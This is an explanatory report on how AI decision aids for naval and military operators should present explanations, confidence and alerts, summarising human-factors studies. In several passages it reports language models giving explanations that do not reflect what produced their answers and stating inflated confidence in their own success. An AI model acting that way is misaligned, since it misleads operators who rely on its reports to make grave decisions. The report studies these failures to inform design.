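| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones when they saw the answer alone, because the researchers had deliberately picked questions whose wrong answers sounded plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. People also couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones. When answers came without sources, they rated Theta's justification 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

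Sources were the only addition that clearly helped people whether the answer was right or wrong, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding sources reduced agreement with it by ten percentage points, even though people opened at least one source only about 28 per cent of the time. If the sources affected only the people who opened them, agreement in those cases must have fallen by about 36 points. Much of that benefit disappeared when an explanation accompanied the sources.

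On these figures, adding an explanation to the sources leads to more correct decisions only if the model is right more than 57 per cent of the time. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold rises to 93 per cent. These numbers come from hard trivia questions and would be different for aircraft, but a navy could calculate its own from an exercise. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, whereas language models sometimes cite sources that are false or don't support the answer.

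People agreed with fewer wrong answers when the explanations visibly contradicted themselves. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so. One put more than two thirds of South America's people in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions may explain part of the difference.

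Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting such inconsistencies for the user. This could be very useful in an operations room, where the inconsistency is often between two sources. On the Vincennes, crew members reported aloud that the airliner was descending while the radar showed it climbing. A language model that summarised both might leave out the disagreement, which is what the captain most needed to know. The answers in the experiment date from the summer of 2024, and newer models may contradict themselves less, which would give users fewer signs of the errors that remain.

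Written reasoning may also leave out what determined the answer. Kim and colleagues point out that a language model's explanation usually gives evidence for the answer but doesn't necessarily reflect how the model reached it. The paragraph on the officer's screen might cite the descent and the radio silence even though the label depended mainly on an earlier message that predicted an attack. She could confirm every fact in the paragraph and still not know about the message.

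Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, whether an explanation reflects the aid's actual reasoning matters less than whether the officer can verify the answer. People, too, often reach a conclusion quickly and work out the justification afterwards, and the justification can still be sound. Fok and Weld are right when the cited facts settle the question, as a live altitude reading settles whether an aircraft is climbing. But when the facts are only partial evidence of an attack, checking them isn't enough, because the officer still has to decide how much to trust the aid's judgement. A misleading explanation of that judgement will also give her the wrong idea of when the aid is likely to fail next.

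### Experienced professionals and a table of models

Most of these experiments used members of the public. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a study for the US National Intelligence University, tested experienced professionals on tasks that resemble an intelligence analyst's work. In one experiment, they counted four-door cars in blurry satellite images with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw only the AI's count. Others saw a table of six statistical models, each with its own count and measures of how well it fitted the data, and had to pick the best model. In the example Hood showed them, the six counts ranged from 4 to 26.

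The people who saw the table counted more accurately. They said they had relied more on the AI, but they had not. In a further experiment, people who could choose between the simple and the detailed format were more accurate whichever they chose, and they disliked the AI less. Hood concludes that letting people choose may matter more than giving them a fuller explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from choice, so it is still unclear whether choice helps.

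The gain from the table is hard to square with the theory that explanations help only through verification, because nobody can use a table of model statistics to check whether a blurry shape is a four-door car. The AI's counts in the experiment were random numbers that averaged out at the right answer, so following the advice on any one image would not reliably give an accurate count. People probably improved by counting more carefully themselves, perhaps because six conflicting models made the AI look less certain. Outlining each car that the AI had counted would have tested verification more directly.

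In a separate experiment with film posters, Hood found that people who felt they were not experts accepted more advice when its format differed from the one they had practised with, such as a percentage instead of words, even though the change gave them no better reason to accept it. An aid should therefore use the same format in training as on watch.

### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

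A language model also lets the officer ask for an explanation instead of searching the display for one. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. About half used a chatbot, and the rest used a dashboard of charts, tables and filters. Both tools gave access to the same simulated factory data, including machine signals, alarms and maintenance records. Each manager completed three tasks, each of which required combining more information than the one before.

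| Task | Average score with chatbot (0 to 1) | Average score with dashboard (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Intermediate | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Complex | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The chatbot had a clear advantage over the dashboard on the simple task, but there was no reliable difference on the other two or overall. Managers who used the chatbot reported a lower workload, though this advantage also shrank after the simple task. They finished the easier tasks faster, but were no more willing than dashboard users to base a later decision on the system alone.

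Figliè and colleagues had predicted that the chatbot's advantage would shrink. A chatbot gives its answers one after another, so a user comparing several facts must remember earlier replies or scroll back to them, whereas a dashboard keeps the facts in view. But every manager did the tasks in the same order, so practice and tiredness may have affected the results. The chatbot also ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now long outdated. A better model might answer the complex questions more accurately, but its users would still have to compare facts across replies.

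The researchers recommend combining questions with a visual display. The watch officer could ask which aircraft have changed height in the last minute, and the aid could highlight those tracks on the map she is already using. She would get an answer quickly and still see the evidence alongside everything else on the screen.

### Seconds, minutes and afterwards

If the officer has only seconds, the best explanation is one decisive fact she can check at a glance. If the aid displays "Would be 'airliner' if climbing" beside an arrow that shows whether the aircraft is climbing, she knows where to look and what the answer would mean. A list of weights gives her nothing to check quickly. A paragraph of reasoning takes too long to read, and evidence from language models suggests it may simply make her more willing to agree. The National Academies committee cites research in which explanations increased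 people's trust without giving them any new information.

When a decision can take minutes, as when a staff approves a planned strike or picks a course of action, the operator has time to check sources. Each important claim should link to the exact image, message or radar record behind it and show how old that record is. The aid should also point out where sources disagree and show the same figures for every plan still under consideration. A language model can help find this material, but its written argument should appear after the evidence or only when the operator asks for it. Some sources will be too secret for the operator to open, and the committee notes that nobody yet knows how withholding part of an explanation affects the people who use it. The display should at least mark claims that the operator can't check for this reason.

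Long explanations belong in after-action review, when the crew knows what the aircraft was and nobody is waiting for a decision. Factor weights and similar past cases are more useful then than during a live decision, because the crew and the developers can compare them across hundreds of tracks. They might find, for example, that the aid labels almost anything from one airfield hostile. In review, it matters a great deal whether an explanation reflects what produced the label, so a language model's own account is not enough. Reviewers can test that account by rerunning the recorded case with one input removed. If the label stays "hostile" without the radio silence, the silence was not decisive, even if the model gave it as the reason.

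## How should the aid say how sure it is?

Suppose the watch officer sees "85% confident" beside the label "hostile" and the recommendation to prepare to fire. The figure could mean that the radar has probably measured the height correctly, that the aircraft is probably hostile, that it will probably attack, or that firing would probably stop it. Endsley and Jones, whose model the National Academies committee cites, distinguish roughly these four kinds of uncertainty.

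| Uncertainty in | Where it comes from | What the officer might read | What she could do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data | Missing, old, conflicting or noisy readings | "Height 40 seconds old" | Ask another ship for its reading |
| The interpretation | How the aid combines and classifies the data | "Hostile 85%, airliner 15%" | Look at the evidence for "airliner" |
| The forecast | Assumptions about what happens next | "In range in 2 to 5 minutes if it holds course" | Watch for a turn |
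| The result of acting | Whether the action will achieve its aim | "30% chance that a radio warning turns it away" | Choose another action |

She would respond differently to each, so one combined figure leaves out what she most needs to know. Uncertainty also accumulates across the four steps. If each has a 90 per cent chance of going right, given that the earlier ones have, the chance that all four go right is only about 66 per cent. An officer who reads "90%" beside a recommendation may think it covers the whole chain when it covers only the label.

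### Calibration

An aid is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When it labels aircraft with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent of those labels should be correct. Nobody can judge calibration from a single label. The table compares three imaginary aids that each label 100 aircraft and get 90 right.

| Aid | Stated confidence | Aircraft | Right labels | Observed accuracy |
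|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90% | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Informative | 96% | 75 | 72 | 96% |
| | 72% | 25 | 18 | 72% |
| Overconfident | 99% | 75 | 72 | 96% |
| | 90% | 25 | 18 | 72% |

The constant aid is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the officer decide which labels to check. If she has time to check 25 and picks them at random, she will find two or three of the ten errors. With the informative aid, she can check the 25 labels marked 72 per cent and find up to seven.

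The overconfident aid would send her to the same 25 aircraft, but its numbers would mislead her about whether to act. A navy with enough records could correct those numbers by displaying "72%" wherever the aid produces "90%". It couldn't fix the constant aid this way, because that aid's output doesn't separate good labels from bad ones.

Researchers often combine both qualities in the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. The constant aid scores 0.090 and the informative one 0.079. This gap is small, even though the officer can find nearly three times as many errors with the informative aid, so a navy choosing between aids should look at the full table as well as the score.

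### How sure is sure enough to act?

Let G be what the officer gains by acting on right advice and L what she loses by acting on wrong advice, and suppose for now that she neither gains nor loses by declining. If the advice is right with probability c, acting gains her on average

cG − (1 − c)L

which is positive only when

c > L / (G + L)

If L is nine times G, she should act only when the aid is more than 90 per cent sure. If a needless radio call does a tenth as much harm as a useful one does good, the threshold for calling is about 9 per cent. A confidence of 60 per cent is therefore enough for a radio call but far too low for an action with a 90 per cent threshold.

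The rule works only if the aid's confidence is calibrated. If L is nine times G, the officer would expect to break even by acting on advice marked 90 per cent. But the overconfident aid is right in only 72 per cent of those cases, so she would lose an average of 1.8G each time she acted on it.

Declining often causes a loss too. If she holds fire and a real attacker hits the ship, the further loss, D, lowers the threshold to L / (G + D + L). If L is nine times G and D is eight times G, the threshold is 50 per cent. These values involve lives, and an officer with three minutes can't settle them at her console. Commanders would have to set a threshold for each action beforehand. The display could then show the threshold beside the aid's confidence so that she can compare them.

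### What confidence did for pilots and students

The best evidence for showing confidence comes from a study of pilots. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle icing. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence. The pilots who saw the aid's confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated its accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

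*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found no such benefit. In each of 200 missions, its 131 students had 25 seconds to choose between two unmanned vehicles, with help from an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. The display showed the aid's reasoning on half of the missions. About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and had learned in training that these labels meant it was right 90 or 60 per cent of the time. The labels were accurate, and each appeared on half of the missions.

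In this study, showing the aid's working raised the rate at which students accepted correct advice from about 86 to 91 per cent, but did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues' pooled analysis found the same pattern. Showing the aid's confidence had no significant overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although students clearly paid attention to it.

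| What students saw | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | Time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence | 88% | 73% | 11.3 seconds |
| Confidence, all missions | 89% | 72% | 11.1 seconds |
| "Somewhat confident" missions | 87% | 74% | 12.0 seconds |
| "Highly confident" missions | 91% | 64% | 10.3 seconds |

When the aid was highly confident, students accepted more of its good advice and more of its bad advice, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. They were no better at telling good advice from bad. They also didn't seem to treat low confidence as a cue to study the aid's working, since seeing the working helped them no more when the aid showed its confidence than when it didn't.

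The students could not have gained much anyway. When there are only two plans and both mistakes are equally bad, advice is worth accepting if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and both labels were above that threshold. Under the standard signal-detection model, someone as good as these students at spotting errors who used the labels perfectly would have made fewer than two extra right decisions in every hundred. By contrast, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, McGuirl and Sarter's aid was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and only 25 per cent when it was low. Those figures fall on either side of the threshold, so knowing the aid's confidence could change what a sensible pilot did. Many pilots reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, which would usually have been correct but made them reject good advice as well.

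The students also had no other task to do. Graded alarms, which signal how likely a danger is, did show benefits in some experiments where participants had a second task. The watch officer may gain more from a confidence figure than the students did, because she can't check everything and needs to know where to look.

Even accurate confidence estimates can lead operators to make more mistakes of one kind. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each, then gave them an aid's estimate that the image had a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of containing a target. The estimates matched how often targets were present. With poor images, students wrongly reported a target in 81 per cent of the empty images that the aid had marked 75 per cent, compared with 57 per cent when they had no aid.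 Spain and Bliss compare this to automation bias, but it could also be good judgement. A student who can't make out anything in the image will be right most often by reporting a target whenever the aid gives 75 per cent, even though this means being wrong about every empty image with that estimate. If mistaken reports are much worse than missed targets, operators need a higher threshold for reporting a target, which they can't work out from the percentage alone.

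The students also interpreted the same confidence figure differently depending on what they had read about the aid. When the images were poor and the aid gave its confidence as 50 per cent, students who had read that it was highly advanced reported a target in 15.7 of 24 images on average, compared with 12.8 for those who had read that it was obsolete.

### Numbers, words, ranges and graphics

Whether an aid states its certainty in numbers or words may matter less than designers expect. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2005 study by Bisantz and colleagues in which people's judgements were about equally accurate with either. It also cites two studies by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. The aid gave its certainty as a numerical rating, as odds such as 39 to 1 or as a percentage, and none of these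 formats improved people's use of it.

Words do cause trouble when several people must act on the same message. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) points out that decades of research have shown that people interpret terms such as "likely" differently. If the watch officer takes "likely hostile" to mean 60 per cent and her captain takes it to mean 90, they may disagree about what to do without realising why. A navy can largely avoid this by giving a few terms fixed meanings, as the experiment with "highly" and "somewhat" confident did, and showing the percentages on the display.

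Language models rate such expressions as more probable than people typically do, so a model that summarises an analyst's report might treat "unlikely" as more probable than the analyst meant. Most of the models in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* converted words to numbers and back consistently, but a few did no better than chance. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that models should imitate, to some degree, the way people express doubt. That could make a chatbot easier to understand, but in an operations room it matters more that a term always means the same thing.

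Ranges suit quantities such as time, height and fuel. "In range in 2 to 5 minutes" shows the officer that she may have only two minutes to act, whereas an average of three and a half could lead her to act too late. A range around a probability is harder to use. If the aid displays "70 to 95% hostile" and the threshold for acting is 60%, the whole range is above the threshold, so it makes no difference to her decision. If the threshold is 90%, the range shows her that more evidence could settle whether to act.

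Where the aid shows its confidence also matters. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) tested two ways of showing the probability of each target's identity on a military map. Users had better situation awareness with labels that were always visible than with dots that revealed the probabilities only on hover. The sample was small, but the result fits the evidence that people often don't open optional details. Forty permanent labels might clutter the officer's map, so the aid could show percentages only for aircraft she might have to warn off or fire on.

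An aid's stated confidence can also slow decisions. The National Academies committee cites a 1990 study by Selcon in which people took longer to decide when an aid's confidence in its recommendations was high. That makes sense if several options look good. An officer who sees three responses marked 90, 88 and 87 per cent has little reason to prefer the first, and she may waste time on differences smaller than the aid's error.

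Users may also absorb only part of the information in a good display. In *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* (2020), people used a display of probabilities to judge weather hazards along a flight path. Their Brier score was 41 per cent better with the most accurate version than with no display, but only 7 per cent better with a version closer to the accuracy of current forecasts. Their judgements were still much less well calibrated than the tool's, and the study recommends training people to use such displays.

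### Language models' stated confidence

A language model will give a percentage when asked how sure it is, but how reliable that figure is varies greatly between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for the probability that each answer was right. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25 per cent every time would get a Brier score of about 0.188, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than the guesser would. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest. The test was small and had only one human participant, but it gives armed forces good reason to recheck calibration whenever a supplier changes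 the model.

A newer model did badly on a harder kind of self-assessment. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved mathematical problems it had at least a 50 per cent chance of solving, and to estimate its chance for each. After they removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The model's estimates averaged 62 per cent, but it solved only nine, or 10 per cent.

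| Stated chance of solving | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The estimates were far too high, but a problem the model solved still had a higher estimate than one it didn't about 71 per cent of the time. This makes the model much like the overconfident aid in the earlier example. The way the researchers built the list probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a model that picks the problems it rates as solvable will pick many that it has overrated. Predicting success on unsolved mathematics is also very different from labelling an aircraft. It is more like predicting whether an agent can produce a workable plan for a staff officer by noon. The officer could reasonably use the agent's estimates to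 decide which tasks to give it first, but not to decide whether she needs a backup.

Smaller models, which might appeal to a ship without a dependable network connection, may state their confidence even less reliably. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. The probabilities a model calculates while generating its answer separate right answers from wrong ones much better than the percentage it writes out. Developers who have access to those probabilities should therefore test them as a basis for the displayed figure. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that suppliers of the leading commercial models often don't provide them.

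*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that users rely too much on overconfident models in more than one language, and links the overconfidence partly to training that rewards the certain-sounding answers people prefer. It also cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which people trusted a model more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty. A phrase such as "I'm fairly sure, but please verify" might therefore make an operator more willing to accept the answer without verifying it. A navy could test this by counting how often operators accept wrong answers with and without the phrase.

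### When the aid can't detect its own limits

An aid's confidence may stay high in the cases it handles badly. Suppose developers trained the officer's aid on airliners, fighters and patrol aircraft, and it has to divide 100 per cent among those three labels. If a new kind of drone appears, the aid has no label for it and may call it a fighter with 97 per cent confidence.

Good calibration in earlier tests doesn't rule this out. Suppose an aid marked 1,000 labels "95%" and 950 were right. Of these 1,000 labels, 980 might be for ordinary aircraft, with 945 right, and 20 for unusual aircraft, with only five right. The aid is calibrated overall, but the labels it marked "95%" were right only 25% of the time for unusual aircraft. The officer is also less likely to catch such errors, since the students rejected less of the bad advice when the aid was highly confident.

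Language models can sometimes tell when they are guessing. ffrench-Constant and colleagues included questions that no model could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models generally reported 25 per cent confidence, which is correct for a guess on these questions, and some were slightly underconfident. But the wording of such questions makes it obvious that the answer is out of reach. A decision aid may have no such clue when, for example, a strange aircraft produces an ordinary-looking radar track.

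Operators may keep relying on an aid even when its display shows that it has become less reliable. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants could let a drone find potholes or inspect the road themselves. In bad weather, a gauge showed a large drop in the drone's reliability, but participants who had only the gauge kept using the drone even though they would have done better inspecting the road themselves. Those who also received a cue that they were trusting the drone too much became better at telling potholes from undamaged road, though not significantly more accurate overall. The watch officer could similarly miss a figure that falls from 95 to 60 per cent while she is on the radio, so the aid should point out a large drop.

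The aid can't detect all of its own limits, so some warnings have to come from elsewhere. Developers can record which aircraft types, heights and weather they tested the aid on, and separate software can compare each new track with that record. If nothing matches, the display should replace the percentage with a statement such as "not tested on aircraft this small and slow". If there are only a few matches, "right in 5 of 20 similar cases" is better than "25%" because it also shows how little evidence there is. This check can still miss a new drone that flies just like a familiar aircraft. If the officer knows from that morning's briefing that such drones are in the area, she has a good reason to doubt the label, and the aid's confidence doesn't take the briefing into account.

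## When should the aid raise an alert?

An alert, such as a tone or a flashing symbol, can draw the watch officer's attention to something she might otherwise miss, like a sharp drop in the aid's confidence. But each alert takes her attention away from something else, and after false alerts she may learn to ignore later ones.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, describes the four things that can happen.

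| | An attack is coming | No attack is coming |
|---|---|---|
| The aid alerts | Hit | False alarm |
| The aid stays silent | Miss | Correct silence |

An aid might give each aircraft a score for how much it resembles an attacker, and alert the officer when the score passes a threshold. Attackers score higher on average, but some airliners score higher than some attackers. With a lower threshold, the aid catches more attackers but raises more false alarms. To catch more attackers with fewer false alarms, the navy needs a better sensor or model.

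### The best threshold

The best threshold depends on how common attacks are and on how much each of the four outcomes matters. Let b be the base rate, which is the share of aircraft that are attacking. Let V_H be the value of a hit, C_M the cost of a miss, V_S the value of a correct silence and C_F the cost of a false alarm. On average, the aid does more good by alerting than by staying silent when

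P(evidence given attack) / P(evidence given no attack) > [(1 − b) / b] × [(V_S + C_F) / (V_H + C_M)]

The left side measures how strongly the evidence points to an attack. On the right, the first bracket grows as attacks become rarer, and the second shrinks as a missed attack becomes worse compared with a false alarm. If one aircraft in 1,000 is an attacker, the first bracket is 999. If warning of a real attack matters as much as avoiding a false alarm, the aid should stay silent unless the evidence is more than 999 times as likely from an attacker as from anything else. If the warning matters 999 times as much, the brackets multiply to 1, and the aid should alert whenever the evidence favours an attack.

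The formula treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but the twentieth in an hour may do more harm than the first, because by then the officer may be slower to respond to a real attack. A designer who counts only the few seconds each false alarm wastes will therefore set the threshold too low.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose the aid assesses 100,000 aircraft, of which 100 are attackers. If it catches 99 per cent of the attackers and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of the rest, it produces 99 true alerts and 999 false ones. Only about 9 per cent of its alerts are true, because harmless aircraft greatly outnumber attackers.

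| | Low threshold | Same aid, higher threshold | Better aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 99% | 94% | 99% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| True alerts | 99 | 94 | 99 |
| False alerts | 999 | 100 | 100 |
| Attackers missed | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 9% | 48% | 50% |

If the navy raises the threshold enough to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, about half of the alerts will be true, but the aid will miss six attackers instead of one. (The middle column assumes that the scores of attackers and of harmless aircraft follow bell curves of the same width.) By the formula, the low threshold is right if warning of an attack matters about 1,000 times as much as avoiding a false alarm, and the higher one is right if it matters about 29 times as much. A navy could reasonably choose the low threshold, but its officers would get ten false alerts for every true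 one.

The share of alerts that are true also depends on how many of the aircraft are attackers. In a war where one aircraft in twenty is an attacker, 84 per cent of the alerts from the aid with the low threshold would be true. If a supplier tests it on recordings in which half the aircraft are attackers, 99 per cent will be true. A navy should therefore ask how often the aid alerts during an ordinary week at sea, and how many of those alerts are true.

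### Responding to alerts and relying on silence

An officer can depend on an alerting aid by acting when it alerts and by attending to other work while it is silent. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer calls the first compliance and the second reliance. This use of "reliance" is narrower than the general sense of acting on the aid's output. In principle, false alarms should affect only how she responds to alerts, and misses should affect only how much she relies on silence. If the aid often raises false alarms but never misses an attack, she should check its alerts carefully and ignore the screen the rest of the time.

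Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which it did in half of the 80 trials. Some had no aid, some had a perfect one, and the rest had an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time. The imperfect aid either raised false alarms or missed failures, and the students knew which to expect.

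| Aid | True alerts | False alerts | Failures the aid missed | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 seconds |

Misses had the effect the theory predicts. Students whose aid missed failures watched the gauge themselves and caught about 95 per cent of the failures the aid missed. When the aid did alert, they responded as fast as students with the perfect aid.

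False alarms harmed performance more widely. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms took more than four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with the perfect aid, and they still accepted 35 per cent of the false ones. They also controlled the joystick worse than students with the perfect aid in trials where no alert sounded. The students with the false-alarm-prone aid seem to have watched the gauge during those trials, although they had no need to because their aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues cite similar eye-tracking evidence from the simulated drone flights in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, where frequent false alarms drew pilots' eyes to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

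One explanation from Dixon and colleagues is that people notice false alarms more than misses, and so come to see the whole aid as unreliable. But false alarms don't always have this effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), a study of cockpit traffic warnings, found that more false alerts made pilots less inclined to respond but improved their performance on the other task. Those pilots may have felt free to leave the traffic display alone because the warnings caught nearly everything.

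Designers shouldn't always prefer misses to false alarms. The students in Dixon and colleagues' study had only one gauge to check, and it left its safe range in half of the trials. But the watch officer can't keep reassessing forty aircraft in case one is the rare attacker her aid has missed.

People adjust to how reliable their aid is. A meta-analysis in Schuler (2024), *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, found that people more often followed alerts without checking them when a larger share of the alerts was true, and relied more on silence when a larger share of the silences was correct. This is sensible, but it is a problem when the aid monitors for rare events. If 9 per cent of alerts are true, an officer who adjusts to her experience will treat each one as probably false.

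### Is an unreliable aid worse than none?

Designers often cite a rule that an aid is worse than no aid if it is right less than about 70 per cent of the time. The rule comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007), which compared people's performance with and without imperfect aids across earlier studies. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison from −2 to 2, depending on whether the aid had significantly harmed or helped performance, and plotted the scores against the aid's reliability. The line they fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

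Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis with a better method in *Separation Management*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They used the size of each effect instead of whether it was statistically significant, and included 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their estimate was similar, at 65 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72. All the harmful effects came from two studies by one research group, one of which is the published version of the joystick experiment. Without those two studies, there would be no crossing point.

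That makes the threshold very uncertain, but it doesn't rule out the danger. In both of those studies, people were also flying an aircraft or controlling a drone, or doing a task that stood in for one of these, whereas most of the studies in which aids clearly helped gave people only one task. Aids that were right 67 per cent of the time greatly helped people searching an artificial display, but aids that were right 64 per cent of the time worsened the performance of drone operators, whose situation is closer to the watch officer's.

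A larger problem is that overall reliability means little when events are rare. If one aircraft in 1,000 is an attacker, an aid that never alerts is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Rein and colleagues found this problem in an FAA tool that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. Its reliability was above the upper bound of the confidence interval when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs for which it had correctly given no alert, and below the lower bound when they left those pairs out. A navy would learn more from the number of attackers missed and the share of alerts that are true.

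A reliable aid doesn't guarantee good decisions. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people used an aid that was good at telling signals from noise (d′ = 3) and stated how certain it was. They combined its judgement with their own so poorly that they did little better than the least efficient model the researchers compared them with. Pairs of people combined their judgements much better.

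### Crying wolf in air traffic control

People may ignore a true alert after many false ones, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Air traffic control is a good place to look for this effect because controllers work with false alerts every day. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that at centres handling aircraft between airports, 62 per cent of alerts about possible collisions and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. They inferred this partly from how often and when controllers responded, so a true alert that a controller ignored could have been counted as a nuisance.

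Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records of 497 collision alerts from five centres to test whether false alerts lead controllers to ignore true ones. Of these alerts, 47 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not respond to true ones less often or more slowly, and their aircraft did not come too close more often. Controllers often dealt with the problem before the alert sounded.

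This is strong evidence because it comes from professionals at work, but it applies to people already watching the aircraft the alert is about. A controller who has seen two aircraft converging can judge an alert at a glance. Someone who hasn't been following the situation has to investigate first, and false alerts make investigating seem like a waste of time. The researchers' journal article, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), notes that investigators have partly attributed some aircraft collisions to a cry-wolf effect.

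False-alarm rates can be far higher than 47 per cent. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 collision alerts that a system in West Africa had raised over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false. At about one a day, these alerts add little work, but controllers there have almost no reason to believe the next one. The paper also warns that where such alerts share a sound with other alarms, controllers might start ignoring those too. On a ship, this would be a reason to give the missile warning its own sound.

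### Alarm floods

Even true alerts can be useless if they arrive faster than anyone can read them. On 24 July 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. An electrical storm had disturbed the plant that morning, and staff tried to keep part of it running. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel and could not get out.

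Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before the explosion, or about one every two and a half seconds. The system gave 87 per cent of its 2,040 alarms high priority, so the priority levels did little to help the operators choose between them. HSE's report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, adds that the control panel's graphics gave no proper overview of the process. To find out where the liquid was going, an operator had to piece together individual readings while new alarms kept arriving.

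EEMUA 191, from a British association of industrial equipment users, and the American standard ISA-18.2 now guide alarm design in such plants. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets out their main targets, using the third edition of EEMUA 191. EEMUA (2024) has since published a fourth.

| Measure for one operator's console | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate | About 1 alarm in 10 minutes |
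| Busiest 10 minutes | No more than 10 alarms |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | Less than 1% |
| Priority of the alarms that sound | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The average rate allows an operator about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover. By these measures, operators at Milford Haven received alarms at about 25 times the maximum rate.

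The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compared alarm targets with practice, and few plants seem to have met them. The target of one alarm every ten minutes allows 144 a day, but the daily averages were 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. There were between 180 and 350 alarms in the busiest ten minutes.

The targets are for large industrial control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them. Even so, they show how accurate an alerting aid has to be. Suppose the officer's aid reassesses each of her forty aircraft once a minute, making 2,400 assessments an hour. If 1 per cent of them produced separate false alarms, she would hear 24 an hour, four times the target of six. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.25 per cent would produce six an hour, leaving no room for true alerts.

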